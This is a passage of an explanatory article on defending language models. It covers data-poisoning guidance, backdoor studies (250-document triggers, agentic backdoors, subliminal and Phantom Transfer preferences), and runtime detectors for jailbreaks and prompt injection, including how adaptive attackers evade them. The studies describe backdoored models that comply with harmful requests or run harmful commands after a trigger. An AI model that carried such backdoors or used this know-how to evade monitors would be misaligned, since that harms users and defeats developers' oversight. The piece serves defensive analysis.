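The agencies advise developers to run anomaly detection before training and to remove data points that deviate statistically from the rest. They also advise repeating this cleaning before fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) and any other process that changes the model's parameters. Once the model is in use, operators should compare the distribution of incoming data with that of the training data to look for drift.

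The agencies also want developers to keep provenance records, which list where data came from and what has happened to them since. These records should be kept in a signed ledger that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. The agencies recommend cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. If anyone alters a single character of the file, its hash no longer matches. They also say that anyone who revises a dataset should digitally sign the revision, to show who approved it. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, they advise developers to abort the run and audit the database.

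The agencies are much less definite about how to recognise malicious text. They call filtering at web scale a "best-effort endeavor" and an active area of research in which it is "currently impractical to prescribe precise methods". They advise organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data to avoid using such data until some infrastructure for establishing trust exists. For most developers of large language models, that would mean giving up their main source of text.

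All of this guidance is voluntary, but Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The requirement applies from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, under an amendment that the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

### Slow and abrupt changes

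The agencies suggest using the speed of a change to tell drift from an attack. They consider gradual change more likely to be drift, and abrupt, dramatic change more likely to come from someone trying to compromise the model, because attackers often want to change a model's performance quickly and by a large amount. Prices, vocabulary and customers' habits, which can cause drift, mostly change gradually.

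As a statement of likelihood, this is reasonable. Suppose an operator notices 1,000 changes in a system's input over several years, and ten of them are attacks. Half of the attackers work slowly, and four out of five harmless changes are slow:

| | Attacks | Harmless changes | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow changes | 5 | 792 | 0.6% |
| Abrupt changes | 5 | 198 | 2.5% |

With these invented numbers, an abrupt change is about four times as likely as a slow one to be an attack. But more than 97% of abrupt changes are harmless, so the rule is true only as a comparison of abrupt and slow changes. The agencies' examples of drift include abrupt changes, such as a data source that switches from miles to kilometres.

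The rule does not work for clearing slow changes. An operator who closes every slow case without investigating it will be right more than 99% of the time but will miss half of the attacks. Attackers can also choose their speed. If all ten attackers learn of the rule and work slowly, the operator will ignore every attack. Slow attacks can succeed. In the traffic experiments, three weeks of 5% growth hid half of the floods.

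Speed is better used only to decide what to investigate first. Even then, it doesn't help find backdoors, because a model with a backdoor can be as accurate as before on ordinary input. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

### How planted text reaches a training set

Some image datasets are lists of web addresses, and developers download the images themselves. If the registration of a listed domain expires, someone else can buy it and replace the images. According to the NSA guidance, controlling enough of a dataset to poison it effectively often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its pages at known times, so a malicious edit made shortly before a snapshot may enter the published copy before any editor can undo it. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to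 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. They recommend taking snapshots of the pages in random order, or freezing edits long enough for editors to review them.

General web crawls have no editors to review changes. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how often a comment planted on a web page would end up in training data. They used pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training dataset. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in stored copies of the pages, then processed the copies with the tools used for Dolma 3.

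About 3.4% of the pages had comments. The planted comment survived text extraction in 72% of cases, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying these figures gives a probability of about 0.13% that a planted comment would reach the final dataset through a page picked at random from the crawl. Even so, 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than Dolma 3 takes from Wikipedia. To get 250 documents into the final dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages, which Graf and colleagues think is feasible with automated posting.

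The filters rejected most pages but hardly distinguished planted comments from ordinary ones. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, and Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference from pages with planted comments significant. A quality filter scores a whole page against a baseline of good writing. The planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so they would barely affect a long page's score.

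These estimates come from one set of filters, and AI companies may use stricter ones. Some websites also guard against automated comments in ways that stored copies don't show, so the true probability may be lower.

### The 250-document study

Earlier experiments on planted text assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of planted documents matters more than the percentage. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute.

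The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each model's training data had 100, 250 or 500 planted documents scattered through it at random. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

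The researchers chose a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured its effect using perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the output's perplexity by more than 50, because text with that large an increase was noticeably garbled.

With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250-document attack worked even on the largest model, which had trained on about 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

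Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They resumed training a model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. A given number of planted examples had about the same effect whether they were mixed with 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

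This casts doubt on the agencies' recommendation to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. Mixing in 20 times as much clean text made no difference here. Continuing to train the German-switching model on clean data alone did gradually weaken the backdoor, although the speed depended on how the researchers had mixed the planted examples into the earlier data.

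### What a filter would have to achieve

A share of 0.00016% is far too small to noticeably affect summary statistics. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest model trained on about 260 million documents, of which about one in a million was planted. Even if each planted document lay ten standard deviations from the mean on some measure, together they would shift the mean by about a hundred-thousandth of a standard deviation, which is too little for daily statistics like Meta's to detect.

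The developer therefore has to score each document separately. A detector with 99% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 248 planted documents and 260,000 normal ones, which is too many to read. However, the developer can delete every flagged document without reading it, which would not work for bank transfers or user requests. In this example, that would remove 0.1% of the text. The loss may fall mainly on rare languages and unusual formats, but most developers could probably accept it.

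Recall is the harder problem. If 100 documents are too few for the attack to work, the filter has to leave no more than 100, however many the attacker plants:

| Documents planted | Recall needed to leave 100 |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 2,500 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% |

The attacker can compensate for a good filter by planting more documents, as long as this still takes little money or effort. The developer does not know how many documents have been planted, and can measure the filter's recall only on attacks that someone has already described.

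Souly and colleagues put the documents straight into the training data without testing any filters, and a quality filter would probably have removed most of the gibberish. Graf and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They tested having a language model rewrite web text before training, as some developers do, and found that this removed similar nonsense but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims written in normal prose. The figure of 250 is therefore the number of documents that must survive filtering, and an attacker may have to publish many more.

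A search for repeated phrases might also expose the planted documents, because they all contain the same trigger. Each occurrence alone looks like a typing error, but 250 of them form a pattern, so this would be a collective anomaly. On the open web, though, many product names, usernames and fragments of code are just as rare, and most are harmless.

### How far the number generalises

Some behaviours may take more than 250 documents to plant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, run a harmful command after a trigger. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents using only clean data.

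When planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens, the largest model ran the command in response to 92.7% of test prompts if the trigger was a word that can occur in ordinary file names, and 10.5% if it was a rare string of characters. This measure favors the attacker because it counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. The poisoned and clean models performed almost equally on general tests, averaging 58.5% and 58.3% at the largest size.

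Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of planted text with the rare trigger. A model trained with about 500,000 planted documents ran the command on 20% of prompts, and one trained with 2,500 did so on 1.4%. Each result comes from a single training run, but they suggest that teaching a model a complicated action takes far more examples than teaching it to produce gibberish. Even the weaker backdoor remained after all the clean training. Every model had the same amount of training data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of planted documents from the effect of their share of the data. It also isn't fully independent of the 250-document study, because Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini worked on both.

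Clean training was more effective against the planted comments that Graf and colleagues studied. They trained models to prefer one company over a competitor, again with planted text making up 0.1% of the tokens. In the largest model (1.3 billion parameters), the preference was 19 percentage points stronger than in a clean model, but fine-tuning on clean conversations reduced the difference to less than three points. More of the effect remained in smaller models. Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern, so it is unclear whether larger models retain more or less of the planted behavior.

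Poisoning that makes a model worse overall scales differently from poisoning that plants a backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how corrupted training data affected language models' predictions of clean text. The loss of quality was approximately proportional to a power of the corrupted share of the data. An attacker who wants to make a large model worse at everything therefore needs a lot of corrupted data, and that kind of attack is easier to notice.

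### Harmless data from a biased model

In all these experiments, the planted text contained the behaviour that the attacker wanted. In 2025, however, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a preference from data that never mention it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the experiment and repeat it with several models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

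Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They delete every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tune a student, which starts as the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and for four animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. In one test by Nief and colleagues, who used 10,000 lists for each animal, the share of Qwen's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

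The filter worked as the researchers intended and left only numbers, but the preference affected which numbers the teacher chose. A teacher with a preference for cats writes the same digit as any other teacher at most positions, but a different one at a few. Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect comes mainly from these few positions and weakens if the student does not learn from them. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports a similar concentration in two other sets of generated text, where five tokens per answer accounted for about 70% of the measured difference between biased and neutral instructions.

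Each number is therefore normal, and only the pattern across thousands of lists is unusual. To detect that pattern, a developer would need to know what the same teacher would have written without the instruction. Someone who buys or downloads a dataset rarely has that baseline.

Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. It depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The effect was strongest when this addition was medium-sized, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also depended on the standing instructions at the start of each conversation. When the researchers tested Qwen without the instructions used in its training, mentions of wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. Llama 3.1 did not show the effect. This is strong evidence that the effect is fragile in open models,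 but Nief and colleagues could not examine OpenAI's models because the company does not disclose how it fine-tunes them.

The original effect also required closely related models, since Qwen learned almost nothing from numbers written by GPT-4o. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, removed this limitation by using short answers to everyday questions instead of numbers. The teacher model had a hidden instruction to favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, and the researchers deleted every answer that seemed to refer to its subject. After fine-tuning on answers from Google's Gemma 3, GPT-4.1 named the favoured subject in 33% to 80% of its replies when asked about its favourites, while models trained on clean answers almost never did.

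The researchers then tried to filter the data. The table shows how much of each dataset two kinds of filter flagged:

| | Word-frequency filter | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Planted examples with a visible trigger word | 100% | 100% |
| *Phantom Transfer* data | 4–5% | 0.1–6% |
| Clean data | 3.6% | 7.8% |

The filters caught every example of the older attack but flagged the new data about as rarely as clean data, even when the judge had a full description of the attack. Four outlier detectors also failed. After each had removed the examples it flagged, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the favoured subject in 30% to 82% of its replies. Rewriting every answer with another model usually weakened the effect but did not reliably remove it.

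The outlier detectors had an especially hard task because the entire dataset was poisoned, leaving no normal examples for comparison. But this does not explain all the failures, since one version of the word-frequency filter used a clean copy of the dataset as its baseline and did no better.

Draganov and colleagues also contradict the 250-document study on what determines success. In their tests, success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than the number, with 2,000 out of 5,000 working as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. One possible reason is that a backdoor links a specific trigger to a specific response, which clean data rarely contradict, while a general preference weakens as the model sees more neutral answers. If so, this attack is very hard to see in the text, but it needs a supplier of a large part of the fine-tuning data.

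Testing the finished model worked better than filtering the data. When the researchers asked the models directly about their preferences, a second model flagged a problem in every test of the poisoned models and in 30% of tests of a clean one. The questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

### What hashes and provenance records can detect

A hash check compares a file with a recorded version of it, so even a replacement that looks ordinary fails. A statistical check doesn't use the file's history, but it can find errors in data that nobody has tampered with.

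| What happened | Hash check | Statistical check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone buys an expired domain and replaces an image on a curated list | Detects the change | Detects it only if the new image looks unusual |
| Someone edits a Wikipedia page just before a snapshot | Misses it, because the recorded hash is that of the edited page | Detects it only if the edit looks unusual |
| A trusted supplier switches from miles to kilometres | Misses it, because the supplier's file is intact | Probably detects it |
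| Someone posts comments on thousands of websites | Misses them, because there is no trusted original | Probably misses most of them |

Hash checks have almost no false positives when a file should never change. Web pages change often, however, and a new date at the bottom of a page alters its hash just as a malicious paragraph would. The agencies acknowledge that web-crawled data have no original version from which a curator could compute a trusted hash. Signatures show who vouches for a dataset, but a supplier can unknowingly sign poisoned data.

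A provenance record can make up for a filter's poor recall. Suppose an attacker plants 2,500 documents through one supplier and a filter catches only 5% of them. Those 125 documents are enough to cast suspicion on the supplier, and the developer can then remove the other 2,375 by discarding everything from that supplier, without having to recognise them. The record also shows how much of the data each supplier provides, so the developer can limit any one supplier's share. The attack in the *Phantom Transfer* experiments depended on a large share, so such a limit would have weakened it unless the attacker could pose as several suppliers.

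This works less well for comments on the open web. A record of the page's address identifies the website, which may be respectable, but not the person who wrote the comment. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing successive copies of a page to find recently added text. Any of these would probably make planting text harder, but would also lose some useful discussion.

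The agencies also propose trusting a piece of web data only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison all of them. This is a sensible test for the caption of a widely shared photograph. But it would also reject accurate information that appears in only one place, and an attacker who can post comments on thousands of sites might be able to create the agreement the test requires.

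## Flagging prompts to a language model as they arrive

If screening the training data misses something, an operator can still try to catch it when someone uses the model. Most attackers don't need to plant documents in the training data, because they can write to the model directly. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in material that the model processes for a user, such as an email.

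Setting a baseline is harder for free text than for insurance claims, which have amounts. A prompt can be about anything, and few long prompts repeat an earlier one word for word. Detectors therefore use a language model to turn each prompt into numbers, then compare those numbers with a baseline.

### Perplexity

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If the tokens that actually follow had high probabilities, the text is normal by the model's standards. Perplexity measures this for a text of *T* tokens:

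perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) × Σ ln *p*(*t*)),

where *p*(*t*) is the probability that the model gave to token *t* after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, and the text is as unpredictable as rolls of a 20-sided die.

Some jailbreaks consist of a harmful request followed by a suffix, a string of text that a program has optimised to make the model comply. The first such programs judged suffixes only by their effect on the model, so the suffixes usually looked like gibberish, which has a very high perplexity. In 2023, Jain and colleagues and, separately, Alon and Kamfonas studied filters that reject any prompt above a perplexity cut-off. These filters are now mainly of historical interest because newer programs also optimise for fluency, as Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) explain in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts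 via Sequential Entropy Changes*.

A single perplexity cut-off can fail even against gibberish. Suppose a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens with an average −ln *p* of 3, followed by 20 nonsense tokens with an average of 8. The nonsense alone has a perplexity of almost 3,000, but the whole prompt averages 3.5, which is a perplexity of 33. A harmless prompt full of unusual code, or in a language rare in the training data, might average 4, which is a perplexity of 55. Any cut-off low enough to flag the attack would also flag the harmless prompt.

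Measuring perplexity in short windows of, say, ten tokens makes the nonsense stand out again. This is much less effective against fluent attacks, and it can flag a harmless prompt that contains a few improbable tokens, such as a serial number.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues wanted to test detectors where perplexity is no help, so they selected harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of fluent attacks. An attack then had a higher perplexity than a harmless prompt only about half the time. Attacks would be easier to separate from ordinary traffic, but the false alerts would still fall mostly on the same people, such as programmers and speakers of rare languages.

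### Adding up small deviations

A fluent attack may make each token only slightly unusual, so a detector can do better by adding up the deviations. The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It starts with *S*(0) = 0 and updates the sum with each new value *x*(*t*):

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *m* − *k*).

Here *m* is the normal mean, and *k* is an allowance that the detector subtracts at every step so that small fluctuations do not accumulate. The detector raises an alarm when *S* passes a threshold *h*. *S* can't fall below zero, so a long period of normal inputs does not build up a negative total that would hide a later change.

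With *m* = 3, *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4, if the values jump from 3 to 5, each one adds 1.5, so *S* goes from 1.5 to 3 to 4.5 and triggers the alarm at the third step. If the values shift permanently to 3.4, each step contributes 3.4 − 3 − 0.5 = −0.1, so *S* stays at zero and never triggers the alarm.

For a larger shift, the delay is about *h* divided by the amount by which the shift exceeds *k*. Lowering *h* or *k* gives faster alarms, and lowering *k* also reveals smaller shifts, but either change produces more false alarms. The table shows this trade-off when the values also have normally distributed random variation with a standard deviation of 1. The figures are averages from a standard approximation.

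| Settings | Steps to detect a jump to 5 | Steps to detect a shift to 3.4 | Steps between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.5, *h* = 4 | 3 | 39 | 340 |
| *k* = 0.5, *h* = 8 | 6 | 170 | 19,000 |
| *k* = 0.2, *h* = 4 | 3 | 15 | 60 |

With random variation, even the shift to 3.4 eventually raises an alarm, because a run of high values can push the sum past *h*. But the same settings produce a false alarm about every 340 steps. If each step is a token, many normal prompts of a few hundred tokens would trigger a false alarm.

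For prompts, the delay matters because it determines how short an attack can be and still get caught. If the suspicious passage ends before the sum reaches *h*, there may be no alarm. An alarm at the last token is as useful as one at the first, because the model reads the whole prompt before it starts to answer.

### Changes in entropy along a prompt

Alshaalan and Rodrigues applied CUSUM to entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token before it reads that token:

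*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where the sum runs over every token the model could expect next. Entropy is zero if one token is certain, and about 1.39 if four tokens are equally likely. In their experiments, optimised suffixes often raised the entropy and kept it high, even when the prompt's overall perplexity was unremarkable.

The baseline comes from the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every user's message. The detector calculates the median entropy of the system prompt's tokens and the median absolute deviation, the same robust statistics that ANTIDOTE used for network traffic. It then calculates how many rescaled median absolute deviations each user token's entropy is from the median and adds these up with CUSUM. Users cannot poison this baseline because they can't add to the system prompt.

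To set the threshold *h*, an operator also needs a collection of harmless prompts similar to real traffic. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used labelled attacks as well in their experiments. They set the allowance *k* to zero, which lets the sum drift upwards by chance and probably makes long harmless prompts more likely to raise an alert.

The main test used 1,012 attacks from five families and 1,012 harmless prompts for each of six open models from the Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen2.5 series, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The entropy detector had F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.77 to 0.85, and the best windowed perplexity filter for each model had 0.74 to 0.83. These scores look better than they are, because flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.67.

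A smaller test on Llama 2 7B reports detection and false positive rates directly. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept 724 attacks fixed and used harmless prompts of increasing perplexity, choosing a new threshold each time:

| Perplexity of harmless prompts, relative to fluent attacks | Entropy detector: attacks detected | Entropy detector: false positives | Windowed perplexity: attacks detected | Windowed perplexity: false positives |
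|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 84% | 29% | 82% | 37% |
| Twice as high | 83% | 20% | 80% | 49% |
| Three times as high | 84% | 18% | 100% | 99% |

The entropy detector wrongly flags unusual but harmless text much less often, but this test excluded Finnish and Swahili because the model splits their words into tokens in extreme ways. Speakers of such languages may be among the people the detector flags most often.

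The improvement comes more from CUSUM than from entropy. On Llama 2 7B, CUSUM reached an F1 of 0.87 with −ln *p*, the quantity behind perplexity, and 0.82 with entropy. Looking at one token at a time gave 0.73 and 0.70, respectively. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because the system prompt provides a baseline for it.

The detector did worse on a family of attacks when that family was left out of the data used to choose the threshold. F1 fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly below windowed perplexity. Part of the drop occurred because each of these tests had far fewer attacks for the same number of harmless prompts, which lowers precision. Still, the result gives little reason to expect the detector to outperform windowed perplexity on new kinds of attack.

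The detector adds a few operations per token to calculations the model already performs. Alshaalan and Rodrigues call the extra time negligible, but they infer this from the number of operations rather than measuring it. The detector also needs the model's token probabilities, which companies that use a model through a paid interface often can't obtain. It covers only suffixes added to a user's message, not instructions hidden in documents.

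The entropy detector's false positive rates of 18% to 29% are too high for it to block prompts by itself, but it can select which ones go to a slower check. In a simulated stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, Meta's safety classifier LLaMA Guard took about half a second per prompt. Sending LLaMA Guard only the prompts that the entropy detector flagged avoided 42% of calls to its first version, and recall fell from 85% to 82%. With the second version, this avoided 34% of calls, and recall fell from 67% to 65%. The reductions in calls are somewhat optimistic, because Alshaalan and Rodrigues picked the thresholds after seeing the results.

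### Changes between a model's layers

A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3 8B). *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes a detector that examines how these numbers change from one layer to the next. The changes tend to be small and regular on normal input. An attack has to divert the model towards a different response, which should cause an abnormal jump somewhere in the stack.

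The detector looks only at the prompt's last token. For each layer, it subtracts the previous layer's numbers, which gives a list of changes *d*(*i*), and calculates

*s* = √(Σ ((*d*(*i*) − *μ*(*i*)) / *σ*(*i*))²),

where *μ*(*i*) and *σ*(*i*) are the mean and standard deviation of each change on clean examples. This works much like a z-score for each number, so a small shift counts for a lot if that number hardly ever varies. The detector then converts each layer's *s* into a z-score of its own and combines the layers using Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how they normally vary together. A modest deviation can therefore give a high score if it breaks the usual pattern, as with the two network links whose readings were ordinary separately but did not fit together.

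The baseline is 200 clean examples, which are too few to reliably estimate the 1,128 correlations between 48 layers, so the calculation pulls the estimates towards a simpler pattern. The threshold is the score that 90% of the clean examples stay below, which should give a false positive rate of 10%. The method doesn't need examples of attacks at any stage.

Min and colleagues tested the detector on four open models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and Gemma 2 9B. The ranges cover all four.

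| Type of input | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Standard "do anything now" jailbreaks, which tell the model to act as an unrestricted AI | 92–100% |
| Milder role-play jailbreaks | 62–100% |
| Harmful requests with an optimised suffix | 65.5–99% |
| Harmful requests with no jailbreak | 27–92% |
| Text instructions hidden in an email or a coding question | 100% |
| Malicious code hidden in an email | 100% |
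| Malicious code hidden in a coding question | 43–100% |

The false positive rate was 13% to 22% in the jailbreak tests and 13% to 19% in the injection tests. Min and colleagues attribute the excess over the 10% target to the small number of clean examples. But chance alone should put the rate below the target about as often as above it, and the average rate was above it for every model. Another possible reason is that the detector scored the same clean examples that had helped set *μ* and *σ*, so they looked slightly more normal than new prompts would.

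The last two rows show a contextual anomaly. Code is out of place in an email, so it scored high with all four models. It stood out much less among other code, and with Llama 3 the detector missed more than half of the cases. The clean examples also have to come from the same kind of use as the prompts being checked. A general set of instructions did not work as a baseline for an email assistant or a coding assistant, so Min and colleagues used 80 clean examples from each setting for the injection tests.

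With Llama 3, the detector flagged only 27% of harmful requests that contained no jailbreak, compared with 13% of harmless prompts. This is a more basic limit, because a dangerous question asked in plain language isn't necessarily an unusual prompt. The model should refuse such questions anyway, but if it doesn't, a baseline of normal input provides little protection.

The detector can also catch backdoors that the screening of training data missed. Min and colleagues planted 56 backdoors with seven kinds of attack. On average, 0.7% to 1.3% of prompts with a trigger got past the detector on three of the underlying models, and 4.2% did on Llama 3. These averages leave out two backdoored models, one based on Llama 3 and one on Qwen2.5 14B, in which 77% or more of the triggered prompts got through. Including them raises the averages to 9.4% for Llama 3 and 6.8% for Qwen2.5 14B. The excluded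 Llama model also showed the planted behaviour on clean prompts, so the "normal" examples contained what the detector was supposed to find.

The detector changed throughput by at most 0.1% on the two models that Min and colleagues timed.

### False positives on real prompts

Both detectors had high false positive rates on test data, and the rates on real traffic may be higher. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, examined four other detectors that use a model's internal signals. They used 200 prompts from a curated collection to set thresholds that would flag 5% of harmless prompts, then applied those thresholds to prompts from real users. One detector, which compares each prompt with 1,600 stored examples, flagged 12% to 27% of the harmless user prompts, depending on the model.

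Setting the threshold on real prompts controlled the false positive rate better but exposed types of attack that the detectors mostly missed. AUROC, the standard summary measure in this field, can hide such gaps. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Suppose every attack of one type scores higher than 90% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 10%. The AUROC for that type is 0.9, which looks good, but a threshold that allows 5% false positives catches none of those attacks.

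Tehabsim and colleagues found that changing the stored examples could improve detection of one type of attack but worsen detection of others. An operator who adds examples after each incident therefore has to retest the detector on older attacks.

### Classifiers trained on attacks

Sommer and Paxson expected machine learning to work better when trained on examples of attacks as well as normal input, and the evidence on prompts mostly supports this. Min and colleagues compared their detector with LLMScan, which also measures what happens inside the model but trains a separate classifier for each type of attack. LLMScan's AUROC was at least 0.98 on every combination of model and attack, while their detector's ranged from 0.65 to 1.00. LLMScan had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on the same types of attack it was tested on. It took about five to 25 seconds per prompt.

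Production classifiers are much faster. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic conversations based on written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the first generation increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the next version. The first version classified prompts and answers separately, so it could miss harm that was apparent only from the two together. The new one classifies each answer in the context of its prompt. A simple classifier that reuses the model's internal calculations screens every conversation, and only suspicious ones go on to a check that uses more compute. The system flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a trial that did not affect users.

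Cunningham and colleagues call this a refusal rate. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, so wrongly blocked requests are at most 0.05% of traffic, or 500 in a million. At the false positive rates in the tests above, the entropy detector would flag at least 180,000 harmless requests in a million, and the layerwise detector at least 125,000.

Part of this difference comes from the tests. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose difficult harmless prompts, whereas most live traffic is nothing like a request for weapons. Anthropic's classifiers also cover a single subject, which is the kind of narrow task that Sommer and Paxson recommended. They are not designed to detect an email containing instructions for an assistant to forward someone's passwords, while the layerwise detector might do so without any examples of such attacks. An operator who can run both would get more from using a baseline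 detector to select cases for a classifier to examine than from replacing the classifier with it.

The published figures measure computation, not how long users wait. Cunningham and colleagues report that the new system uses a fortieth as much computation as a version that checked every conversation with one large classifier, and that version used about 50% more than the first generation. If the 23.7% figure applies to the same setup, the new system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

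### Deciding before the model answers

Inline flagging must be fast because every user waits for the check, including the vast majority who have done nothing wrong. If an operator allows a tenth of a second for a check that finishes before the model starts, LLaMA Guard is too slow at half a second, and LLMScan is far too slow. The operator can instead run a slow check while the model writes and hold back the answer until the check finishes. This hides some of the delay but wastes computation on every answer the operator then blocks.

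The decision also has to come before the output can do harm. Both 2026 baseline detectors use numbers available once the model has read the prompt, so they can stop the model before it writes the first word. Anthropic's system assesses the prompt, then keeps checking the answer in batches as the model writes it. It can catch an attack that becomes clear only in the answer, though some of the text may have reached the user by then. Stopping halfway may be good enough for an explanation of a chemical process, but a payment or file deletion usually takes effect all at once.

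A detector needs a rule for scores near its threshold. *CT0* (2026), a report on a research model for cybersecurity, tests one such rule. A fast classifier scores every prompt from 0 to 1 in about 8 milliseconds. Scores from 0.3 to 0.7 count as uncertain, and a slower model classifies those prompts. The test used 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones written to resemble attacks.

| Method | Harmful prompts detected | False positives |
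|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier, threshold 0.3 | 88.9% | 6.7% |
| Fast classifier, threshold 0.2 | 95.5% | 16.2% |
| Fast classifier, with uncertain cases sent to the slower model | 94.4% | 14.8% |

The second model seems to have added very little. Lowering the fast classifier's threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 gave nearly the same result, with a difference of three false positives among the 210 harmless prompts. Yet about 34% of the prompts went through the slower model. If that model took half a second, as LLaMA Guard does, the average wait would be about 0.18 seconds, but a third of users would wait more than half a second. An operator should set a time budget for the slowest cases as well as the average, and check that adding the second model works better than adjusting the fast classifier's threshold.

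The operator can instead refuse uncertain prompts, answer them without giving the model access to tools, or answer them and have someone review the conversation later. The operator also needs a rule for checks that don't finish in time. Letting those prompts through gives attackers a reason to overload the system, while blocking them can make the whole service seem down to users when traffic is heavy.

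### Attackers who know the detector

Attackers who adapt to a published detector have usually got past it, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Most of the detection rates above are for attacks that were not adapted to the detector being tested. The entropy tests included suffixes optimised for low perplexity and some optimised to deceive LLaMA Guard, but none optimised against the entropy detector itself. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that attackers may find suffixes that disturb entropy less.

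Min and colleagues tested adaptive attacks only for backdoors, not for jailbreaks or prompt injections. Their attacker controlled the model's fine-tuning and knew everything about the detector, including its baseline. They tried three backdoors in Llama 3 that the detector had caught every time before the attacker adapted. When the attacker tried hardest to evade it, the detector missed 76.5% of triggered prompts for one backdoor, 16.5% for another and 4% for the third. A simpler detector that used a single layer missed at least 90% for all three, so combining layers made adaptation harder.

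People were offered rewards for defeating Anthropic's classifiers. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a single method that made the model protected by the final system answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. This is the strongest evidence in the group, but it covers only weapons questions and depends on how skilled and motivated the participants were. Nobody in the reward programme found such a method against an earlier two-stage version either, but experts working outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

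## Watching the sequence of queries sent to a model

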